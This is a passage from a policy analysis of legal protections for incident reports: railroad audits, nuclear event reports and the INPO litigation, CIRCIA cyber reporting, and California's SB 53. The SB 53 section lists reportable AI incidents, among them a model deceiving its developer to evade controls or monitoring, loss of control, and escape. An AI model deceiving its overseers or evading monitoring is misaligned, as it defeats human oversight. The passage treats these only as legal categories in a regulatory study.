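The evidence is thin, and the most detailed part of it is discouraging. In 1989 the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, compared what railroads had reported for 1987 with their own files. By then the use bar was 88 years old. GAO's *FRA Needs to Correct Deficiencies in Reporting Injuries and Accidents* (1989) covered five railroads, one of which had kept too few records to check. At the others, the auditors found large gaps:

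| What the auditors checked | Reported to the FRA | In the railroads' files |
|---|---|---|
| Workdays lost through 156 injuries at four railroads | 2,176 | 8,023 |
| Equipment and track damage in 171 accidents at four railroads | $6.8 million | $10.3 million |
| Injuries costing at least 10 workdays, among 180 at three railroads | 51 | 90 |
| Reportable accidents in two Union Pacific divisions | 51 | 91 |

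The auditors also reviewed 521 injuries that railroads had decided not to report and found that 61 met the FRA's reporting criteria. In two of its divisions, the railroad CSX had reported 550 injuries to the FRA but omitted another 53, roughly 9% of the total.

These results show that a use bar alone is not enough to secure accurate reports. They are much weaker evidence that the bar had no effect, because every railroad had the same protection and so there was no comparison group. The audit also mostly counted injuries, days and dollars. It did not test whether railroads were frank about why accidents happened, which is where, on the candor view, protection should matter most.

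GAO blamed poor procedures. Safety offices sent in the first damage estimate from the scene, although repair shops usually had a better one within a day or two. They also did not check with the claims offices, which knew how long injured employees had been off work. Amtrak left 32 injuries out of its reports on a single accident at Chase, Maryland, though it is unlikely to have expected to hide them. In the samples GAO reviewed, one company, the Chicago and North Western, had reported every case it should have. Its safety and claims staff met monthly to compare lists, and it waited for the repair shop's figures. It had the same legal protection as the others, so that protection does not explain its better reporting.

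Carelessness may not fully explain the errors, since almost all of them made the railroads look safer, and a company has less reason to fix a procedure whose mistakes favour it. But fear of lawsuits is a poor explanation for hiding a worker's injury from the FRA when the worker has already filed a claim. GAO proposed requiring railroads to adopt internal controls and having inspectors check them. CSX said it reported 5% to 10% more injuries in 1988 because it had started comparing its injury and claims records every week. GAO's *Railroad Safety* (1989) lists the recommendation on internal controls as implemented.

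Almost all the evidence on road data predates the legal protection. States said they feared liability, though they also had an interest in being harder to sue. The Department of Transportation, which had less to gain, shared their concern about the effect on the data. According to the National Academies, the department noted in 1986 that accident tracking in many states did not cover the whole state highway system. Fear of liability could explain that gap, but a shortage of money or staff could explain it equally well. Comparing the surveys from before and after 1987, 1991 and 1995 would be a reasonable test, because the protection became stronger each time while the duty to survey stayed in place.

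Medical devices offer an even better opportunity to compare protected and unprotected reports. Hospitals and manufacturers write separate accounts of some of the same deaths, and only one of the two is protected. A researcher could check both accounts against the patient's medical record to see which left out more. In 1997 Congress told the FDA to plan for reporting by a representative sample of hospitals instead of all of them, but that decision may reflect the burden of reporting more than concerns about candor.

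## Nuclear power: when public-records law itself separates compelled from volunteered reports

American nuclear plants are required by law to report failures, and those reports are public. The industry also writes reports for its own use, which it has shared with the regulator on condition that they stay confidential. Judges separated the two kinds of report in 1992 by interpreting the word "confidential" in the Freedom of Information Act, whereas for hospitals Congress did so by statute. The Supreme Court largely undid the judges' distinction in 2019.

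### An open channel and a closed one

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* requires the operator of a nuclear power plant to send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a report within 60 days of discovering certain events. Some are serious, such as a fire that threatens the plant's safety or a radioactive release far above the normal limits. Others harm nobody, such as an unplanned emergency shutdown or any condition that could have stopped a vital safety system from working, even if the plant did not need the system at the time.

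Suppose a technician leaves a valve closed after a test, and the operator finds a month later that neither pump in an emergency cooling system could have delivered water. The reactor never needed the water, so this was a near miss. The Institute of Medicine wanted hospitals to report near misses voluntarily, but a nuclear operator has to report this one. The operator must explain the event clearly enough for an engineer who does not know the plant, and give the cause of each equipment failure or personnel error "if known". If human performance was a root cause, the operator must discuss why. It must also describe its planned remedies, mention similar earlier events at the plant, and name someone the NRC can call.

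The rule has no confidentiality clause. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Event Report Guidelines* list these reports among publicly released records, and the agency's website names the plants. The NRC compels operators to explain their failures and lets the public read the explanations, whereas Maine keeps hospitals' root cause analyses confidential.

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the industry set up the second channel by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that every American operator had joined by the time of the 1992 ruling. INPO collected and analysed information about significant events, partly by asking plant employees for candid comments. It sent the resulting reports to its members, some other companies in the industry and the NRC, none of which could pass them on without INPO's consent. The Department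 of Justice's *Exemption 4 Under Critical Mass* (1993) quotes a trial judge as saying that the reports went "to nearly everyone who may be interested except the public-at-large".

Wei and Heim suggest that learning and accountability may need separate reporting systems. The nuclear channels do not fully separate these purposes, because Nuclear Regulatory Commission training material lists sharing operating experience with the plants as one purpose of the mandatory reports.

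### Eight years of litigation over INPO's reports

The dispute behind the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) began in 1984, when an advocacy group called Critical Mass asked the NRC for INPO's reports. The NRC refused under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from someone outside the federal government.

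The Act does not define "confidential". Since 1974, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had used a test from *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton*, a case about audits and other financial records that companies had to submit to run concessions in national parks. The court held that information was confidential if releasing it would probably either make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future or cause substantial harm to the supplier's competitive position. It essentially took the inducement view, reasoning that disclosure in that case presumably would not make such information harder to obtain, because the companies had no choice about supplying their records.

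INPO's reports were a harder case because INPO had volunteered them, but the NRC could have ordered plant operators to hand over their copies. In 1986 the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, ruled for the NRC anyway, because he thought compulsion "less conducive to candor, accuracy, and timeliness". An appeals panel disagreed in 1987 and wanted the NRC to show that obtaining the reports another way would create a significant risk of making them less valuable.

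In 1990 the trial court ruled for the NRC again, on the new ground that releasing the reports would harm the agency's efficiency and its cooperation with INPO. A second panel rejected that reason in 1991 and asked for testimony from "working-level employees" on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO's analysts. Their testimony would have been useful evidence on candor, even though they had an interest in the outcome. But the full court withdrew the 1991 ruling, reheard the case, and decided it on a ground that did not require the testimony.

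### What the court held, and why

The court voted seven to four to keep the *National Parks* test for information that the government requires people to supply. It created a simpler test for volunteered information, under which commercial or financial information is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. INPO did not release its reports to the public, so the NRC could withhold them.

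The D.C. Circuit reasoned that the government can compel people to supply some information but depends on their goodwill for the rest. If the government discloses what a volunteer told it in confidence, that person will probably refuse to cooperate again. The court therefore said that the government's interest is in the "continued availability" of volunteered information and the "continued reliability" of compelled information.

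The word "reliability" left some room for the candor view. The court accepted that publication could make compelled information less accurate, and cited an earlier case about statements that consultants had to file with a government department. An agency could withhold compelled information for this reason only if it showed that release would reduce the quality of what it received. For volunteered information, the court treated the damage from disclosure as "common sense" and asked for no evidence.

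Agencies then had to decide which submissions were voluntary. In its 1993 guidance, the Department of Justice told them to ask whether they had the legal power to require the information, and whether they had used it. If an agency had the power but hadn't used it, the submission was voluntary, as in INPO's case. But information that a company had to supply in order to bid for a government contract counted as required, even though the company had chosen to bid. On that reasoning, the road surveys in *Guillen*, which authorities had to carry out to receive federal money, would also have counted as required.

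### Ginsburg's dissent and the fear of collusion

Critical Mass warned that the new test would let agencies and industries keep information from the public by agreeing that industry would volunteer reports instead of the agency requiring them. The group alleged that this had already happened when the NRC dropped a planned large expansion of mandatory reporting after INPO promised to manage a voluntary system and share the results. The court did not decide whether this was true, but replied that the Act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public.

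Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, objected in her dissent that a company could now make a whole category of information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and no judge would ask whether the custom was reasonable. She also thought the decision defeated the Act's main purpose, which is to let people see how well agencies work. INPO's reports described the causes and potential hazards of safety-related events, and the NRC's response to them would have helped the public judge the regulator. The NRC had conceded that it could compel the same information.

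Ginsburg gave the example of *Teich v. FDA* (1990), which concerned animal tests and consumer complaints about silicone breast implants, all "voluntarily submitted" to the FDA. A trial court found that the exemption did not apply, partly because the FDA could have compelled submission of the same material. Under the new test, a company in that position would have a much better argument for secrecy, since companies do not customarily publish results that make their products look bad.

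Her objection is strongest for material like this, because test results exist whether or not anyone promises to keep them secret. It is weaker for INPO's reports, which depended partly on what employees chose to tell an analyst. Even if the NRC ordered operators to hand over existing reports, it could not make employees speak as freely the next time. The majority's standard protected both kinds without distinguishing between them.

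### How *Argus Leader* removed the distinction

The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* describes how the Supreme Court reconsidered the word "confidential" in a case about food stamps. Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the programme received in benefits each year. A trial court found the evidence of competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. The Food Marketing Institute, a trade group for grocers, took over the appeal.

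In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court held that "confidential" has its ordinary meaning of private or secret, so suppliers do not have to prove substantial competitive harm. It saw no persuasive reason to give the same word two "radically different constructions", as the D.C. Circuit had done for compelled and volunteered information. The tests have changed as follows:

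| Period | When compelled information was confidential | When volunteered information was confidential |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 to 1992 | If release would probably impair the government's access to information or cause substantial competitive harm | Same test |
| 1992 to 2019, in the D.C. Circuit | Same test as before | If the supplier did not customarily release it |
| Since 2019 | If the supplier customarily and actually keeps it private, and perhaps only if the government has given some assurance of privacy | Same test |

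Compelled reports can therefore now be kept secret on much the same terms that the D.C. Circuit had reserved for volunteered ones. The Supreme Court reached this result by relying on dictionaries from the 1960s, and did not have to decide whether secrecy makes reports more candid.

### Where compulsion still matters

The Court did not decide whether information counts as confidential only if the government gave an assurance of privacy. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, which mainly covers cases through 2022, the federal trial court in Washington treats the lack of an assurance as one factor, while some other decisions have assumed that an assurance is necessary. But several courts have held that information is not confidential if the agency told suppliers it would publish the information.

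A regulator that can compel reports therefore has an advantage. It can announce that it will publish the reports and still receive them, whereas a regulator that relies on voluntary reports would probably lose many of them if it did the same. By the same reasoning, a nuclear operator would struggle to claim that its mandatory event report is confidential, because it knows that the NRC makes these reports public.

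To withhold a document, an agency must also be able to foresee some harm from releasing it. The trial court in Washington asks how release would damage an interest that the exemption protects, for example by hurting the supplier's business and so discouraging others from submitting similar information. Discouragement is harder to argue when the law compels the submission, but an agency can still argue that companies would be less candid in what they submit. In *Wilson v. FCC* (2022), a judge accepted that an agency could reasonably fear this, although its evidence was too vague to win at that stage. The federal appeals court in New York looks instead for commercial or financial harm to the supplier, which does not depend on whether the report was voluntary.

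An incident report may fail an earlier part of the test, because the exemption covers only commercial or financial information. In 1998 a federal court in Illinois held that records of medical emergencies on flights did not become commercial just because the emergencies happened during an airline's operations. The D.C. Circuit did accept INPO's safety reports as commercial, and its 1987 panel had noted that disclosure could affect the fortunes of INPO's members. But in 2023 it held in a different case that the commercial consequences of disclosure do not by themselves make information commercial. An AI developer therefore could not be sure that the exemption would cover its account of a model's dangerous behaviour. The federal Act does not govern California's AI law, which has its own public-records exemption.

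### Candor in the two channels

Supporters of the inducement view can point out that the current mandatory event reporting system, which dates from 1983, obtains accounts of equipment failures and human error without offering secrecy. Supporters of the candor view can reply that the NRC already received those reports and still spent eight years in court defending the confidentiality of INPO's reports, which suggests that INPO's contained something the mandatory ones did not.

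The voluntary reports may have added franker comments from employees, or analysis that drew on many plants, which no single operator could easily supply. Comparing the mandatory and voluntary accounts of the same event would help settle the matter, but INPO's rules keep outsiders from seeing the voluntary one. Judges and officials in the litigation believed that confidentiality made the reports franker, but the litigation did not test that belief.

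The nuclear industry, where open mandatory reporting and private exchange have coexisted, is unusual. It has few operators, and the NRC stations its own inspectors at their plants. The regulator is therefore fairly likely to find a failure that an operator hides, so p in the earlier calculation is high. Many of the reporting criteria also leave little room for argument, since it is harder to dispute whether a reactor shut down than whether an event was "serious".

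The operators also have financial reasons to help each other avoid accidents. Under federal law, a severe accident at one plant can require the owners of all the others to help pay compensation, and the companies insure much of their property through an insurer they own together. Three Mile Island damaged the reputation of the whole industry. When INPO began, most American utilities were regional monopolies, so a utility had little reason to fear that another member would use its candid report to take its customers.

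The leading AI developers are also few, and a disaster at one could hurt the others. But they compete directly for customers, have no comparable system of shared insurance, and have no government inspectors stationed in their offices. If a law copied the NRC's public reports without its inspectors, developers would have a reason to hide failures recorded in their internal logs and could do so easily. A confidential exchange might work better for those failures, but each developer would have to trust its competitors with the information.

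## CIRCIA: a cyber reporting duty with protections attached

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies that run services such as power and water to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Congress decided to protect mandatory and voluntary reports equally, unlike in the nuclear industry, where mandatory reports are public and voluntary ones are private. CIRCIA protects the company that files the report, whereas European aviation law mainly protects individuals. CIRCIA's reporting provisions don't protect an employee whose employer punishes them for what a report contained.

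Before CIRCIA, the government relied on companies to volunteer this information. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the change to two attacks. In one, hackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software, which many government agencies used. The other shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast.

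### What companies will have to report

The U.S. Code gives a company 72 hours to report an incident from when it "reasonably believes" that the incident has occurred. The company must report a ransom payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too minor to report. It must also send updates if it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. It must preserve the relevant data as well. CISA's rule will define which companies and incidents the Act covers.

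Suppose a gas pipeline company covered by the rule discovers on Monday morning that ransomware has locked its scheduling system. It must report the attack by Thursday morning. If it pays the attackers, it must report the payment within 24 hours.

The report must name the company and describe the affected systems, the weaknesses the attackers exploited and the defences that were in place. If the attackers entered through a server that staff had known for a month was unsafe, an honest description of the defences comes close to admitting fault. Congress put railroads in a similar position when it made them state the causes of accidents under oath, and it kept those reports out of damages suits too.

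The company still has a lot of discretion. The deadline depends on when it comes to believe an incident has occurred, and it has to supply the listed details only "to the extent applicable and available". It may also have a law firm file the report, so the lawyers who already dominate the response to many cyberattacks can decide how much to tell the government.

### Five protections for the company

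U.S. Congress attached these protections to the reports:

- **Public records.** The reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and from state and local public-records laws.
- **Privileges.** Filing does not waive any existing legal protection, such as the one for trade secrets.
- **Suits over filing.** Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report that complies with the Act and the rule.
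- **Evidence and discovery.** Claimants can't obtain the report or use it in court, and regulators can't use it in their own proceedings. The same applies to any document created for the "sole purpose" of preparing it.
- **Regulation.** Federal, state, local and tribal governments can't use information obtained solely through a report to regulate the company, which includes penalising it.

The public-records exemption covers these reports by name, so it avoids the argument over the word "confidential" that kept the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in court for eight years. The bar on suits applies only to suits over the filing itself. It would stop a software supplier from suing the pipeline company for naming its product in the report, but it would not stop a customer from suing over the attack.

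The limit on regulators covers the information in a report as well as the report itself. It ends if a regulator learns the same facts another way, much like the European immunity for pilots. It also does not apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. Regulators can't use a report to penalise the company, but they can draw on it when they write new cybersecurity rules.

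CISA must make each report available to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours, and some of them may regulate the company, whereas NASA keeps pilots' reports away from the FAA. The aviation rule also bars the FAA from using information "derived" from a report, a word that CIRCIA's limit on regulators does not contain. If an agency read about the unsafe server, inspected the company and found it, the company would argue that the evidence came solely from the report, and the agency would argue that it came from the inspection. The Act does not clearly settle which is right.

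CISA must conceal which company was the victim when it shares information from the reports with the public or with other infrastructure operators, but it does not have to when it shares that information within the government.

### How a company keeps or loses protection

Companies may voluntarily report incidents that fall below the threshold, and may add more detail to a required report than the rule requires. Congress gave this voluntary information the same protection as required information, which avoided the problem in the Kentucky hospital cases, where judges had to separate what the state required from what the hospital had volunteered.

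The treatment changes if a company refuses to cooperate. When CISA's director has reason to believe, perhaps from a news story, that a company failed to report an incident, the director may ask the company about it. The answer gets the same protection as a report filed on time. If the company does not answer within 72 hours, or answers inadequately, the director may subpoena the information. A company that defies the subpoena can be held in contempt of court.

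Information obtained by subpoena can have much more serious consequences for the company. If the information may justify a penalty or prosecution, the director can send it to the Attorney General or the relevant federal regulator, who can use it for either purpose.

| How CISA gets the information | Does the public-records exemption apply? | Can a regulator use it to penalise the company? |
|---|---|---|
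| Required report | Yes | No, unless the regulator accepts CISA reports in place of its own |
| Voluntary report, or extra detail in a required one | Yes | Same |
| Answer to the director's first request | Yes | Same |
| Answer to a subpoena | The exemption does not mention it | Yes, if the director refers it to a federal regulator |

So a company keeps its protection by cooperating before CISA has to compel it, whether or not the law required the report. This is closer to the candor view, although a pure version of that view would not make protection depend on cooperation. It doesn't fit the inducement view, which would have left required reports unprotected. Congress in effect made the possible loss of protection part of the penalty for holding out.

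The penalty may come too late to make companies file on time. CIRCIA's reporting provisions set no fine for missing the deadline. The final rule must cover other ways to enforce the duty, including suspending companies from government contracts, but those matter less to a company that sells little to the government. Without a fine, even a well-protected report saves a company no money, as the earlier calculation showed for voluntary reports. A company that stays silent can still receive full protection by answering if CISA later asks about the incident, so it has no financial reason to file before then.

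This second chance encourages a company that missed the deadline to come forward, and it is fairer to one that honestly didn't recognise an incident. The director must also consider how hard it was to tell that a reportable incident had occurred. But CISA can ask only about incidents it has some reason to suspect, and those are the ones a company was least likely to keep secret anyway. The Act also exempts state and local governments from the requests and subpoenas, so a city that runs its own water system would have a duty to report but little reason to fear ignoring it.

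Reports that arrive on time but leave out something important are harder to deal with, because CISA would first have to suspect that something was missing. The director can then request more information if a company has failed to report "in accordance with" the Act, which probably includes leaving out required details.

CIRCIA's bar on using reports as evidence also has no express exception for reports that a company knows to be false. By contrast, a hospital that knowingly files a false report about a medical device loses its protection, and prosecutors charged Cruise over its false report to NHTSA. Read literally, CIRCIA might stop prosecutors from showing a jury the report they say is false. A court may well reject that reading because it would protect the dishonesty the Act is supposed to prevent, but Congress could have avoided the question by adding an exception.

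### What claimants and regulators can still get

The Act leaves evidence that exists independently of the report open to discovery. In the pipeline example, this would produce roughly the following results in a lawsuit:

| Evidence | Can a customer who sues obtain it? |
|---|---|
| The report to CISA | No |
| Notes that staff wrote only to prepare the report | No |
| An engineer's email about the unsafe server, sent a month before the attack | Yes |
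| Server logs | Yes |
| A technical investigation that the company needed to repair its network and also used for the report | Yes, unless another privilege covers it |
| What the engineer remembers | Yes, by questioning the engineer under oath |

The technical investigation is likely to cause the most argument over which documents CIRCIA protects. In the BayCare case, the Eleventh Circuit refused to limit the hospital privilege to documents with only one purpose, because nothing in that law did so. CIRCIA does contain such a limit. Most companies need to find out how an attacker got in whether or not they have to tell CISA, so few of their most informative documents will qualify for protection.

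This is good for claimants, who can prove their case much as they could before the Act. But the Act also encourages candor less than one might expect from its long list of protections. A company can describe the unsafe server frankly to CISA without giving claimants a new document, but it still has reason to avoid writing about the server anywhere else, and if it writes less down, it may have less to tell CISA.

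Regulators also keep their existing powers. A regulator that requires its own incident reports can still demand one about an attack that was reported to CISA, and CIRCIA does not protect that report just because it resembles the one CISA received.

Filing only one report saves a company paperwork, but it can give the company's account to an agency that may penalise it. The Act lets a company skip the CISA report if it must send substantially similar information to another federal agency on a similar timetable, and that agency has an agreement to share reports with CISA. But the limit on regulators covers only information obtained through reporting "directly" to CISA, so a company that used this exception would probably lose that protection. It would also lose the protection if its regulator agreed to accept the CISA report instead.

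### Why nobody has tested the mandatory protections

The reporting duties take effect only on dates that CISA sets in its final rule, which it has not yet published. CISA proposed a rule in spring 2024 (*CIRCIA Draft Regulations*, 2024) but missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final rule. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. The rule was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The government has not released the rule's text, and it is unclear how much CISA changed in response to comments, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

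Many of those comments asked CISA to cover fewer companies, reduce the burden and align the rule with other federal reporting requirements. These requests concern how much companies must do, which the protections do not change. A company protected from lawsuits over its report can still resent having to write it while restoring its systems.

For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Companies can report voluntarily, and an older programme for critical infrastructure information can protect what they submit from disclosure. In November 2026, CISA introduced a more detailed form for these reports. It includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, hacking, an insider or social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and describes what attackers did using terms from a widely used catalogue of their methods. Specific questions can make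 reports more useful without changing legal protections, because leaving out a fact nobody asked about is easier than giving a false answer.

Once the duties begin, the Act will produce some useful data. CISA must brief congressional leaders every month on how many reports it received, counting required and voluntary ones separately. It must also publish each year how often it asked companies about unreported incidents and how often it issued subpoenas. To learn what companies omit, CISA could compare a sample of reports with the companies' own technical investigations, much as GAO did with railroads' files.

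### The 2015 Act: protection without a duty

Congress had already tried protecting information without requiring companies to share it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (also commonly called CISA, but separate from the agency) lets companies voluntarily share cyber threat information with each other and the government. They mostly share indicators, which are technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website.

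*The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists the Act's main protections. The Act protects companies that follow its rules from liability for sharing information, including antitrust liability, which might otherwise discourage competitors from exchanging it. It also exempts the information from federal and state disclosure laws. In return, companies must remove personal information before they share.

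The Act closely ties protection to voluntary sharing, as its rules for state and local governments show. Threat indicators shared with those governments are "deemed voluntarily shared information", and the governments generally may not use the indicators to regulate a company's lawful activity. Federal agencies may use shared indicators only for purposes the Act lists.

Seven years later, Congress decided that a duty to report was still necessary. The Congressional Research Service says CIRCIA reflects a judgment that the government had to compel information to get a more complete picture of cyberattacks. This suggests that protection alone had not brought in enough information. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the earlier law covers indicators, which can help others block an attack before it reaches them, while CIRCIA covers reports that explain attacks that have already succeeded.

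The laws also differ in how long their protections last. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that CIRCIA has no expiry date. The 2015 Act was set to expire after ten years, and Congress did not renew it by then.

### What happened when the 2015 Act lapsed

The Act expired on September 30, 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress restored it about six weeks later, on November 12, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). It expired again on January 30, 2026, and returned on February 3, a date Inside Privacy confirms. Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) mentions "a handful" of lapses, but the dates in the other accounts support only two.

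A stopgap law prevented a third lapse in autumn 2026 by moving the Act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). A bill introduced in the House on December 8 would extend the Act again.

A lapse like this could be good evidence about whether protection matters, because Congress did not let the Act expire in response to a change in sharing. The main obstacle to a long renewal was Senator Rand Paul, who wanted to add a provision to stop the government from pressuring social media companies over speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). If companies shared much less during the six weeks without protection and resumed afterwards, that would be a good sign that the protections had encouraged sharing.

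Some people expected a dramatic fall. A Senate staffer, Emily Park, warned of "an 80–90% reduction in cyber threat information flows", as Parvez (2025), in *Cyber Threat-Sharing Law Nears Expiration*, reported a month before the first lapse. Accounts from the lapse itself disagree:

| Who | What they reported | What it was based on |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official | Sharing was "holding steady" | His view of the agency's exchanges with industry |
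| An opinion article | Indicators shared through formal channels fell by more than 70% | Unnamed "preliminary data" |
| The security chief of Health-ISAC, a healthcare information-sharing group | Companies were less willing to share with the government | Experience in one sector |
| A director of the Business Software Alliance | Companies involved lawyers more before sharing | Experience of its members |

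Andersen's comment comes from The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*, and the opinion article appeared in CyberScoop. CNAS reported the other two accounts and concluded that sharing "did not collapse" but slowed. That is the most plausible reading, since lawyers may well delay a company's decision to share without changing it. A delay can be serious when an attack is spreading. But none of these accounts is a published measurement that others can check, and each source had a reason to present the lapse in a certain way. Andersen's agency wanted to show it could still do its job, and the industry groups wanted the law renewed.

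Even if the 70% figure is accurate, it would be hard to interpret, because sharing also changed greatly while the law stayed the same. The number of indicators fell by 96% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped sharing, according to the American Security Project. The volume of threat information then rose from about 1 million items in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, according to BISI's *Expiry of the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Law (CISA)*. The number of participants in the federal sharing programme also fell by 65% from its 2020 peak, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General (2025), which thought the programme might rely too heavily on one partner. When so much depends on one contributor, the total can fall sharply even if most companies share as much as before.

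The total is also a poor measure of how much companies share, because government agencies supply most of the indicators in that programme. The government was shut down for much of the first lapse, so fewer staff may have been available to send or receive information. Health-ISAC's security chief noticed less information coming from the government. IT-ISAC, a sharing group for technology companies, says security teams now care more about whether indicators are relevant than about how many they receive.

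Companies also had some reason to expect that Congress would restore their protection. During the shutdown, Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill to make the protection retroactive, and the February 2026 law extended the Act back to its original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A company that shared an indicator in October 2025 therefore took a smaller risk than if the Act had lapsed permanently.

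Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal. But he thought the longer period of uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Existing members already have contracts, equipment and colleagues they trust, while a newcomer's lawyers have to approve the whole arrangement. Three dozen business groups have asked Congress to renew the Act for ten years, according to Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*. They have an interest in keeping the protection, but Daniel's observation is a reasonable argument for renewing it for more than a few months at a time.

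A better test would track how many indicators each company shared, and how quickly, before, during and after the first lapse, with government contributions counted separately. Even that would be weak evidence about incident reports. A company that reports a successful attack has to describe its own defences, and is more likely to be sued over what it reveals than one that shares the address of a malicious website, which mostly describes what an attacker did. Companies could keep sharing indicators without protection and still be guarded about their own failures, so the mild effects of the 2025 lapse are not a good reason to drop CIRCIA's protections before anyone has used them.

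## California, New York and the EU: AI reporting duties and what protects the reports

CIRCIA's duties have not begun, but California has required AI developers to report certain incidents since January 1, 2026. New York's duty starts on January 1, 2027, and the European Union's AI Act also imposes reporting duties. All three laws keep reports at least partly confidential, but none protects a company's incident report with a use bar or enforcement immunity.

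### California: a high threshold and a short form

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which is one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
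- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law uses this term for the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped control.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
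- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the last of these can happen without harming anyone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), records that late amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Lawmakers made the changes to address opponents' concerns, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

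A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Unlike a nuclear operator, the developer does not have to explain the cause or describe a remedy. It may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to.

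Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they face no fine under the law if they don't.

SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public-records law. The Legislature found that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. It didn't justify the exemption as a way to encourage companies to report or to be candid. The safety reason applies equally to compelled and volunteered reports, but it doesn't support keeping a report out of court, where a judge can restrict who sees it. An injured person can still demand the company's copy in a lawsuit, and nothing in SB 53 stops the Attorney General from using a report to seek a penalty.

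Cal OES may also pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Once a federal agency holds a copy, the federal public-records law governs its release, and to withhold the report, the agency may have to argue that it is commercial information.

SB 53 more fully protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting serious dangers or violations of the law to the Attorney General or federal authorities. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

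### An invitation to report that may not come with protection

SB 53 also has a small voluntary tier, under which frontier developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving models below the computing threshold. The law should be clearer about whether the public-records exemption covers these reports.

The exemption applies to a report of a critical safety incident submitted under the same section as the invitation, which suggests that it covers both mandatory and voluntary reports. But all four kinds of critical safety incident involve a frontier model, the second because of how catastrophic risk is defined. Taken literally, the definition excludes every incident involving a smaller model, so the invitation covers nothing and the exemption protects no voluntary reports. A court would probably avoid a reading that makes the invitation meaningless.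 The problem may be left over from drafting, because the late amendments also removed smaller models from the bill's scope. The chapter on employees defines "critical safety incident" to include incidents involving smaller models.

Developers may well need an answer. At an August 2026 hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic described one of the models in her company's recent security incidents as a non-frontier model, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

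The law has a larger gap for frontier models themselves, because it does not invite developers to report incidents that fall short of the four categories. A developer could still send Cal OES an account of one, but the exemption for critical safety incidents would not clearly apply, and the developer would have to rely on more general exceptions in the public-records law. American aviation law protects volunteered information but leaves compelled information open to disclosure. SB 53 comes close to the reverse, since its exemption covers the required reports but may not cover these voluntary ones.

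Large developers could partly get around this by describing a near miss in the risk summaries they must send Cal OES, which are exempt. These summaries, normally due every three months, cover their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so the near miss would have to bear on those assessments.

### New York and Illinois

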